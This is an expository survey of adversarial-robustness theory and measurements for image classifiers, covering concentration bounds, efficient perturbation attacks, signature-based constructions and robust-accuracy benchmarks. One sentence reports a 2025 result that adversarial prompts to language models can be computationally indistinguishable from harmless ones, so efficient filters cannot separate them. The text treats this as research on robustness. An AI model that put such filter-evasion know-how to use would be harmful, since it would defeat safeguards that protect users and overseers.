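Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, let the adversary submit any input to $h$ and see its answer, ask for the true label $c$ of any input, and draw fresh inputs from the distribution. The adversary can't see how $h$ works internally, but the attack only needs to know whether a chosen input is in the error region, which the adversary can learn from its queries to $h$ and $c$.

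Access to $c$ is a strong assumption for photographs, because a person would have to label every image the adversary tries. An attack under the prediction-change definition requires access only to $h$.

With this kind of access, no efficient attack can work if the risk is extremely small. Suppose the error region is a Hamming ball that contains a fraction $10^{-20}$ of all 10,000-bit strings, and its centre is a random string that the adversary doesn't know. Half of all strings are within about 460 bit flips of the ball. But each query lands in the ball with probability $10^{-20}$, so even $10^{15}$ queries find an error with probability at most $10^{-5}$.

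### Settling one coordinate at a time

For larger risks, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give an efficient attack on any product distribution under Hamming distance. It fixes the input's coordinates one at a time, from first to last. Let $q$ be the probability that the input ends up in the error region if the remaining coordinates are random. At the start, $q$ equals the risk $\mu$. Once every coordinate is fixed, $q$ is 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 if it has failed. The adversary estimates $q$ by completing the input at random many times and counting the errors.

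At each coordinate, the adversary applies these rules with a threshold $\tau$:

1. If some value would raise $q$ by at least $\tau$, use the value that raises it most.
2. Otherwise, if the existing value would lower $q$ by at least $\tau$, replace it with the value that makes $q$ highest.
3. Otherwise, keep the existing value.

The replacement in rule 2 never lowers $q$, because $q$ is an average over the possible values of the coordinate, and at least one of those values gives a result no smaller than the average.

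A higher threshold means fewer changes. Each change improves $q$ by at least $\tau$ over either its previous level or the level the existing value would have given. Since $q$ rises by at most $1-\mu$ on average over the whole procedure, the average number of changes is at most $(1-\mu)/\tau$.

But a high threshold also makes failure more likely. The coordinates that the adversary leaves alone move $q$ up or down by less than $\tau$ each, with no tendency to lower it. Over $n$ coordinates these movements typically add up to about $\tau\sqrt{n}$ at most, and the attack fails only if they use up the initial $\mu$. By Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of this kind, the probability of failure is at most $e^{-\mu^2/(2n\tau^2)}$. The threshold therefore has to be of order $\mu/\sqrt{n}$. If a share $\gamma$ of inputs may remain out of reach, the average budget is

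$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}}.$$

This is of order $\sqrt{n}$ for a fixed initial risk, as in the existence theorem, but the factor $1/\mu$ makes it large. For raising the error from 1% to 99%, the formula exceeds $n$ unless the input has more than about 212,000 coordinates. When the risk is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which ordinary learners can reach with a polynomial number of examples, the theorem gives no useful bound for any $n$. The running time is polynomial, but the proof's bound on it is too large to be practical. It grows as $n^{12}$, which is $10^{48}$ for 10,000 coordinates, before other factors.

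### Comparing ratios instead of differences

The three-bit example shows why the attack can fail when the initial risk is small. The only error is 110, so $q$ starts at 1/8. Suppose $\tau = 0.3$ and the first bit is 0. Keeping this bit lowers $q$ by 1/8, which is less than $\tau$, so the adversary keeps it. But no string that starts with 0 is an error, so $q$ is now zero and the attack has already failed.

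*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) fixed this by comparing ratios. Its procedure changes a coordinate if doing so multiplies $q$ by at least $e^{\lambda}$, or if the existing value would multiply $q$ by $e^{-\lambda}$ or less. The procedure therefore always replaces a value that would make $q$ zero, so an adversary who knows $q$ exactly always ends in the error region. With $e^\lambda = 2$ in the three-bit example, the procedure sets the bits to 1, 1 and 0 in turn, and $q$ doubles each time, from 1/8 to 1. The adversary flips only the bits that differ from 110.

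To count the changes, Etesami and colleagues follow $\ln(1/q)$, which starts at $\ln(1/\mu)$ and ends at 0. Each change reduces it by at least $\lambda$, again compared with either its previous level or the level without the change. Chance can raise it, but by at most $\lambda^2/2$ per coordinate on average. Therefore

$$\lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{changes}] - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu},$$

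and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)/n}$ gives an average of at most $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\mu)}$ changes. This is exactly twice the upper bound on robustness from McDiarmid's inequality, so finding an error costs at most a factor of two more than the proof that one exists.

The same factor appears when the budget is a limit on every input. With exact values of $q$, their proof implies that

$$2\sqrt{n\ln\frac{1}{\mu\gamma}}$$

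changes are enough for all but a share $\gamma$ of inputs, which is twice Talagrand's budget. The table gives the number of changes that raise the error to 99% for inputs with a million coordinates.

| Initial error | Existence theorem | Search by ratios | Search by differences, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,302 | 4,604 | 9,207 |
| 1% | 3,035 | 6,070 | 460,362 |
| 0.0001% | 4,292 | 8,584 | no useful bound |

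The adversary has to estimate $q$ from random completions, and it needs more of them to estimate a ratio accurately when $q$ is smaller. The procedure therefore aborts if $q$ falls too far below its starting level, which Etesami and colleagues prove rarely happens. The running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\mu$ and $1/\gamma$, and the budget stays of order $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\mu\gamma)}$. An efficient attack exists whenever the risk is at least one over some polynomial in $n$.

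Both procedures decide about each coordinate without looking at later ones. An adversary who poisons training data can therefore use them while the examples are still arriving.

### Why the search has to look far from the input

Etesami and colleagues prove that no search that tests only strings within the budget can be efficient for every error region. This is a reason to test random completions, even though most of them differ from the original input in a large share of their coordinates.

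Suppose an adversary tests only strings within the budget. Until it finds an error, every test has the same result, "no error here", so the results can't guide its next choice. It would do just as well by choosing the whole list of strings in advance.

To defeat any such list, Etesami and colleagues write each bit as $1$ or $-1$, choose a secret sign $a_i$ for each position, and let the error region be all strings $z$ with $\sum_i a_i z_i \le 0$. For a million bits, this sum is typically about 1,000 in absolute value. Flipping 3,000 bits without knowing the signs typically changes the sum by about 110, and the probability of changing it by 1,000 in the right direction is below $10^{-18}$. An adversary who knew the signs could make that change by flipping only 500 bits.

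Random completions avoid this problem because about half of them are errors, whatever the signs are. To find a given bit's sign, one can compare how often errors occur when the bit is $1$ and when it is $-1$.

### Gaussian inputs and the sphere

Etesami and colleagues extend the attack to other spaces by translating an input into a space where the attack already works, attacking it there and translating the result back. Both translations must approximately preserve the distributions, and translating an input there and back must return a nearby point. The return translation must also not stretch distances too much.

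For Gaussian inputs, the attack turns each of the $n$ coordinates into $n$ bits, with more 1s for a larger value. Flipping one bit changes a coordinate by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The attack flips order $n$ of the $n^2$ bits, so the absolute changes to all coordinates sum to order $\sqrt{n}$, up to the usual factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\mu\gamma)}$.

The attack for product distributions gives a weaker result for Euclidean distance. It changes about $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates of a Gaussian input, each by at most order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the perturbation's length is of order $n^{1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. Errors exist at a distance that doesn't grow with $n$, but a perturbation of order $n^{1/4}$ is a vanishing fraction of a typical input's length.

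The result for the unit sphere follows from the Gaussian one. Giving each point a random length turns it into a Gaussian vector, which can be attacked and then scaled back to the sphere. The attack may move a point by a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$, again up to logarithmic factors, while errors exist at distances of order $n^{-1/2}$.

### Problems on which only a slow adversary succeeds

On other distributions, the difficulty of finding perturbations can protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built classification problems with this property from digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message without the private key.

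Their first construction starts with any classifier $h$ on bit strings that has a low ordinary risk but is vulnerable to small perturbations. Each input in the new problem has three parts:

- an original input $x$
- a short signature of $x$
- the public key for checking it, in an error-correcting code that allows recovery of the key even if a fixed share of its bits are wrong

Every input comes with a fresh pair of keys. The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. It outputs $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and reports tampering otherwise. A report of tampering counts as a failed attack.

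An efficient adversary can raise the risk above the ordinary risk of $h$ by at most a negligible amount. To change $x$, it would need a valid signature for the altered version, which it can't forge. It could create its own pair of keys and sign the altered $x$ itself, but replacing the public key means changing more bits of the code than the budget allows. Changing only the signature doesn't change $h(x)$.

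An adversary with unlimited time can perturb $x$ as before and then try all possible signatures until one is valid. For example, suppose a signature has 500 bits, the encoded key has 100,000 bits, and the code can correct up to 10,000 flipped bits. An efficient adversary fails even if it can flip 10,000 bits, while one with unlimited time needs at most 500 more flips than it needs against $h$.

The classifier contains no secrets, so reading its code doesn't help an efficient adversary. But the protection comes entirely from the signature, and the classifier also reports tampering when the change is harmless, such as a single bit of random noise in $x$.

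Garg and colleagues also give a construction in which the classifier must always output a label. Half of the inputs contain many copies of a valid signature and have label 1, and the rest contain copies of an invalid signature and have label 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. Changing its answer from 1 to 0 would require invalidating every copy, which exceeds the perturbation budget. Changing it from 0 to 1 requires only one valid signature, which an adversary with unlimited computation can find but an efficient one can't. The risk is therefore almost zero against efficient adversaries and one half against computationally unlimited ones.

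This second result depends on the corrupted-instance definition, which Garg and colleagues use throughout. An input with one valid copy among many invalid ones never occurs in the data, so the distribution doesn't determine its true label. If the concept also assigns it label 1, the classifier is correct and the error-region risk is zero.

### Why this doesn't contradict the product-space theorem

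Signed inputs don't have independent coordinates, because the signature depends on $x$ and the key. In a product distribution, the adversary can change an early coordinate and keep the later ones, since their distribution doesn't depend on the change. If the adversary changes $x$ in a signed input and keeps the rest, the signature is no longer valid.

Etesami and colleagues extend their procedure to dependent coordinates, but their adversary tampers with a process that is still running. After each change, the process redraws the later coordinates to fit the earlier ones. For signed inputs, this would produce a new key and a new signature after $x$ changes. The resulting input is valid and has the wrong label, but it differs from the original in far more bits than the adversary changed. The model suits protocols in which several parties take turns sending messages to produce a random bit.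 *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studies such protocols when an adversary may replace a given number of messages.

### Robustness of this kind requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose adversaries with unlimited computation can successfully attack an efficient learner's classifiers noticeably more often than efficient adversaries can, on a distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample. Then an efficient procedure can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm can find one with more than negligible probability.

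The proof expresses the attack as a formula. For a classifier $h$ and an input $x$ with label $y$, the formula requires that $x'$ be within the perturbation budget of $x$ and that $h(x') \neq y$, so its solutions are exactly the adversarial examples. Combining many such formulas turns a modest gap between the two kinds of adversary into a problem that efficient algorithms almost never solve. If P equalled NP, finding a solution would never be much harder than checking one, and no such gap could exist.

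Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap of this kind also yields tools for cryptography, such as functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also leave open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers for natural tasks such as recognising images.

Computational limits can also hinder the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes a result from the same year on language models, in which adversarial prompts can be computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones. In that case no efficient filter can separate the two, though one with unlimited time might.

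## Measurements on image data

The theorem for concentrated spaces applies to photographs only if their distribution is concentrated. No formula describes that distribution, so researchers have tried to estimate its concentration from samples. They have also measured how the perturbations that fool trained networks change with the number of pixels.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

For hypotheses with a risk of at least $\alpha$, the lowest possible adversarial risk at budget $b$ is

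$$\inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\}.$$

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates this number from a finite sample of images. Searching all possible sets would be infeasible and would give misleading answers. For example, tiny balls around the most isolated 5% of the images contain 5% of the sample, and expanding them takes in few other sampled images, but they contain almost no images outside the sample.

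The search therefore covers only sets that are simple and stay simple when expanded. If the adversary may change each pixel value by up to $b$, the error region is everything outside $T$ boxes. For Euclidean distance, it is a union of $T$ balls. The search for boxes works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the most crowded ones.
2. Sort these into $T$ clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
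3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. Adjust the number of images kept in step 1 until the region contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the sample.
4. On images that the search did not use, count how many lie in the region and how many lie in its expansion.

The boxes keep errors away from crowded areas, where a small expansion would reach many images at once.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the best value over such sets converges to the true one if $T$ grows and the sample contains at least $T^4$ images. For the 40 boxes they used on CIFAR-10, that would be 2.56 million images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. The search is also heuristic and may miss the best boxes. The held-out images matter more than the theorem, because they show how much a given region really grows, however the search found it. (This check isn't fully independent, since the number of boxes was itself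 tuned on the test images.)

On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images and grew to 18.1% at a budget of 8/255. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a region with 1.2% of the images grew to 7.2% at a budget of 0.3. They compared these regions with networks that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images in 2018. The CIFAR-10 network's error was 12.7% without an attack and 53.0% under attack, while a region that started at a size similar to the error without an attack grew only to 29.2%. The MNIST network's error under attack was 10.7%, close to the 8.3% for a comparable region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was nearly as robust as possible.

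That conclusion depended on the search having found a nearly optimal region. A region that grows slowly proves that concentration does not force a higher adversarial risk. But if the search finds no better region, one may still exist outside the family of sets searched.

### Half-spaces

Better regions did exist. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary. The error region is then every image $x$ with $w \cdot x \le t$, for some direction $w$ and threshold $t$. Changing each pixel value by up to $b$ can lower $w \cdot x$ by at most $b\sum_i |w_i|$, so the expansion is another half-space:

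$$w \cdot x \le t + b\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Few additional images enter the error region if their values of $w \cdot x$ are spread widely compared with this shift. For example, a classifier might err on the darkest 5% of photographs. A perturbation budget of 8/255 can lower an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only photographs within 8/255 of the brightness cutoff can become errors.

Prescott and colleagues start from the principal components of the data, the directions in which the images vary most. They raise each component's entries to various powers, which changes how evenly the weight is spread over the pixels, and keep the direction whose half-space grows least.

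They tested the method on random Gaussian vectors with 784 coordinates, for which they could calculate the right answer. With a budget of one standard deviation per coordinate, the best region with 5% of the probability grows to 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.4%, and the box search gave 89.8%. On images, the two methods compare as follows:

| Data and budget | Boxes, before and after expansion | Half-space, before and after expansion |
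|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.2% to 3.6% | 1.2% to 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.7% to 8.1% | 5.1% to 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% |

The MNIST network that had seemed close to the limit was far from it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, little uncertainty remains. Expanding a region that contains 5% of the images cannot reduce its share, so the true minimum after expansion is between 5% and about 6.3%. The test sets contained 30,000 images, so the standard error of the upper figure is roughly 0.14 percentage points.

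Concentration therefore explains almost none of the vulnerability of networks trained on these images, at least for perturbations of this size. But the result doesn't provide a robust classifier. A classifier that errs only in the half-space must be correct on every input outside it, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any learning algorithm could find one.

### Errors where people disagree

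A learned classifier is unlikely to make its mistakes in the region that grows least under small perturbations. Zhang and Evans (2021) show this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two Gaussian classes, one on each side of a flat boundary. Among regions of a given small probability, the far tail of one class grows least. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and real classifiers make their mistakes near the boundary.

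They therefore consider only error regions whose images have uncertain labels. They use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the share of people who chose label $y$ for image $x$, and $c$ the image's official label. The label uncertainty of $x$ is

$$1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y(x).$$

An image's score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was as popular as the official one, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. If 60% of people chose the official label "cat" and 30% chose "dog", the score is 0.7.

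The average score is below 0.1 over all test images, but it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for images that the robust networks of the time misclassified. Zhang and Evans then searched for the region that grows least among those with an average score of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% error before an attack, they estimate that accuracy at a budget of 8/255 can reach about 82%, compared with 90% when the search ignores labels. The best network then available reached 66%. For a classifier with 5% error before an attack, they estimate a limit of 91%.

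These figures are not firm upper limits on robustness, although Zhang and Evans describe them that way. They came from a greedy search, and a better search could find an equally uncertain region that grows less, as happened when the search used half-spaces instead of boxes. The sample was also small, because Zhang and Evans searched only half of the test images, and a region with 5% of that half contained about 250. The required uncertainty of 0.17 is based on the mistakes of existing networks, and a future network might make different ones.

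The human labels may also help with defence. When Zhang and Evans excluded the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, one robust network's accuracy under attack was 60.4% on the rest, compared with 59.5% on all images. The most it could have reached was 60.7%, if the network had misclassified every excluded image.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with a different architecture. The table compares these results with the estimated limits for a classifier with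 about 5% error on CIFAR-10. Accuracy without an attack is in brackets.

| Budget | Limit, ignoring labels | Limit, uncertain labels | Best on RobustBench | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | 93.7% | 91.0% | 75.3% (93.6%) | 75.0% (95.8%) |
| Euclidean distance 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 87.3% (95.5%) | 86.1% (97.0%) |

At 8/255, the best networks are about 16 points below the lower of the two limits. At the Euclidean budget, the gap is about 4 points. The comparison is approximate because the limits use the error-region definition and the leaderboard uses the corrupted-instance definition, though the two definitions should nearly agree for perturbations this small. Stronger attacks could only lower the measured accuracies.

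Progress over time is further evidence that the data alone don't explain the vulnerability. On the same test images, accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 47% in 2018 to 66% in 2021 and 75% by 2024. A limit set by the distribution of the images would have applied equally to all these networks, so at least 28 points of the 2018 network's vulnerability came from its design and training.

Wu and colleagues compared training a network on CIFAR-10 images alone with training it on a mixture that was 90% synthetic images, drawn from a pool of 50 million produced by a generative model. Adding the synthetic images raised accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8% under a simpler attack than AutoAttack, and from 77.2% to 94.4% without an attack. With synthetic data, a larger network and five times as much training together added about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

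Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel finds that networks trained to withstand perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The most robust network errs on 6.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Training for robustness thus enlarges a network's error region, the set that is expanded in the concentration bounds.

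Accuracy on perturbed images is lower for harder tasks. The best network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reaches 44.8% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the best network reaches 62.1% at a budget of 4/255.

### The same images at several resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, while the bounds concern what happens as the dimension grows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore compares the same pictures at different sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank three sets of larger images to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, which correspond to between 12,288 and 480,000 values per colour image:

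- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

For each set and size, the researchers trained four architectures, each in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a program that removes noise from it. They trained 192 networks in total.

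Before attacking them, they estimated how localised the classes are. They drew a box around all the images of a class, with sides along the principal components, and computed

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

The volume is then $e^{-\lambda n}$, and a typical side of the box has length $e^{-\lambda}$. For the seed images, the average $\lambda$ over classes rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. At 96 pixels the box fills about $10^{-34{,}900}$ of the cube. $\lambda$ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generators.

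### Why the cube bound gives no guarantee here

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues for the cube weakens in proportion to the maximum density $U$ of a class. If the whole class lies in a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$, then $U$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$. Write $\gamma$ for the mean squared change per pixel value, so that $b^2 = n\gamma$. Even with the smallest possible $U$, the bound on the share of images that are safe from attack becomes

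$$\frac{e^{n(\lambda - \pi\gamma)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

In high dimension this is below 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds roughly $\lambda/\pi$. With $\lambda = 0.80$, the threshold is about 0.25, enough to turn any image into uniform grey. With $\lambda = 2.91$ at 96 pixels, the threshold corresponds to a perturbation of length 160 in a cube whose diameter is 166. By contrast, a $\gamma$ below 0.001 was enough for attacks that could produce any wrong label to fool each network in the study on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

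The value of $\lambda$ is much less certain. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. Images at 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, but each seed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. Three hundred photographs vary in at most 299 directions, so nearly all sides of the box measure variation that these alterations created. The researchers describe the altered versions as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

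The number of images per class stayed at about 30,000 while the number of dimensions grew ninefold. When the two numbers are close, a sample varies less in some directions than the distribution it came from. For independent Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise $\lambda$ by about 0.37 between 32 and 96 pixels, which is a sixth of the rise for the seeds.

The box is also guaranteed to contain only the images used to draw it. In any fixed direction, a new independent image has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones. Over 27,648 directions, it would fall outside the range almost twice on average, so many new images would lie outside the box. But a box can also be far larger than the curved set of images inside it, which makes $\lambda$ too small.

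None of this makes the cube bound informative. The largest $\gamma$ that the study reports for an untargeted attack on its most robust networks is about 0.0007. At that value, the bound is uninformative in high dimension for any $\lambda$ above roughly 0.002, so the estimates of $\lambda$ would have to be hundreds of times too high for the bound to matter.

But a large $\lambda$ is weak evidence about whether robust classifiers exist. The box around the whole seed dataset has an exponent of 2.31 at 96 pixels, not far below the 2.91 for single classes, so most of the localisation is common to all seed photographs and doesn't separate the classes. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarge images by replacing each pixel with a block of copies, $\lambda$ is infinite but the best achievable relative robustness doesn't change.

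### Change per pixel and total length

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked each network with many small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. For each network, they report the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This figure fell as resolution rose. The next table gives it for the most robust network at each size, and converts it to Euclidean length by multiplying by $n$ and taking the square root. (The conversion assumes that the attack altered images at the stated size.)

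| Image set | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9, 2.2, 3.8, 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0, 2.7, 4.1, 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000033 | 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.3 |

For spread-out classes, the cube bound gives a perturbation budget that doesn't depend on the dimension. If robustness followed this bound, the perturbation's length would stay constant as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels wide, and the mean squared change per pixel would fall 39-fold. If robustness instead stayed the same relative to the image, the mean squared change would stay constant and the length would grow 6.25-fold.

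The results lie between these two cases. The length grew 1.6-fold for seeds, 2.6-fold for food, and only 1.3-fold for the generators, where it showed no steady trend. Individual networks varied even more. Among the undefended networks for food and generators, the length at 400 pixels was between 0.54 and 2.4 times the length at 64 pixels.

The perturbations are also larger than the bound would give for spread-out classes. If two classes each evenly filled half of the cube, a perturbation of length 0.7 would be enough to change the prediction on 90% of inputs for any classifier that separated them. The attack on the most robust food network needed a length of 5.2 at 400 pixels. The attack may have missed shorter perturbations, but the difference is what one would expect if the classes are not spread out.

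Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label needed longer perturbations. Theory for spread-out classes predicts that the extra length doesn't grow with the dimension. As the images went from 64 to 400 pixels, the extra length, averaged over target labels, fell from 2.7 to 2.3 for seeds but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 for food and from 0.8 to 1.2 for the generators. The prediction roughly holds for seeds but fails for food.

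Higher resolution usually improved accuracy on unaltered images, so at very small perturbation budgets the networks for larger images could have the lower adversarial risk. Their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew.

### Data, architecture or training

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. In some of their measurements, the choice of network mattered more than resolution. On food images at 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool a network varied 140-fold among the 16 networks, while raising the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels reduced it less than sixfold for the best network. All 16 networks classified the same images, so the geometry of the data can't explain the differences between them.

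Much of that variation comes from training. Adversarial training raised the mean squared change required on these images 33-fold for ResNet-50. Architecture also matters, but no architecture was the most robust in every test. ResNet-50 was the most robust on the food task at every resolution, while three different architectures led on the generator task, depending on the resolution.

Adversarial training may also have produced part of the trend. Its attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If these are Euclidean lengths, as is usual for this kind of attack, the networks were trained against perturbations of length at most 2, whatever the image size. The mean squared change from the largest training perturbation would then have been 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. Adversarial training can't explain the whole trend, because the undefended networks for food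 also became easier to fool per pixel, by factors between 6 and 28.

A shortage of examples could affect all of these measurements. The seed networks learned from 3,600 photographs at every image size, even as the number of values per photograph grew from 12,288 to 480,000. Larger images also contain fine detail that a network can rely on and an adversary can alter. This detail may matter most for the generator task, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that classification depends on weaker cues.

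The trend can appear even when the network's input layer stays the same size. One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. Without a defence, it still became about six times easier to fool on food images, measured by mean squared change, as the original resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

Copying each pixel of the 64-pixel-wide images into a 4 by 4 block would make them 256 pixels wide without adding detail. This would separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of image detail. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem on enlarged images implies that the best possible classifier would tolerate the same mean squared change at both sizes. If trained networks tolerated less on the enlarged images, their architecture or training would have to be the cause.
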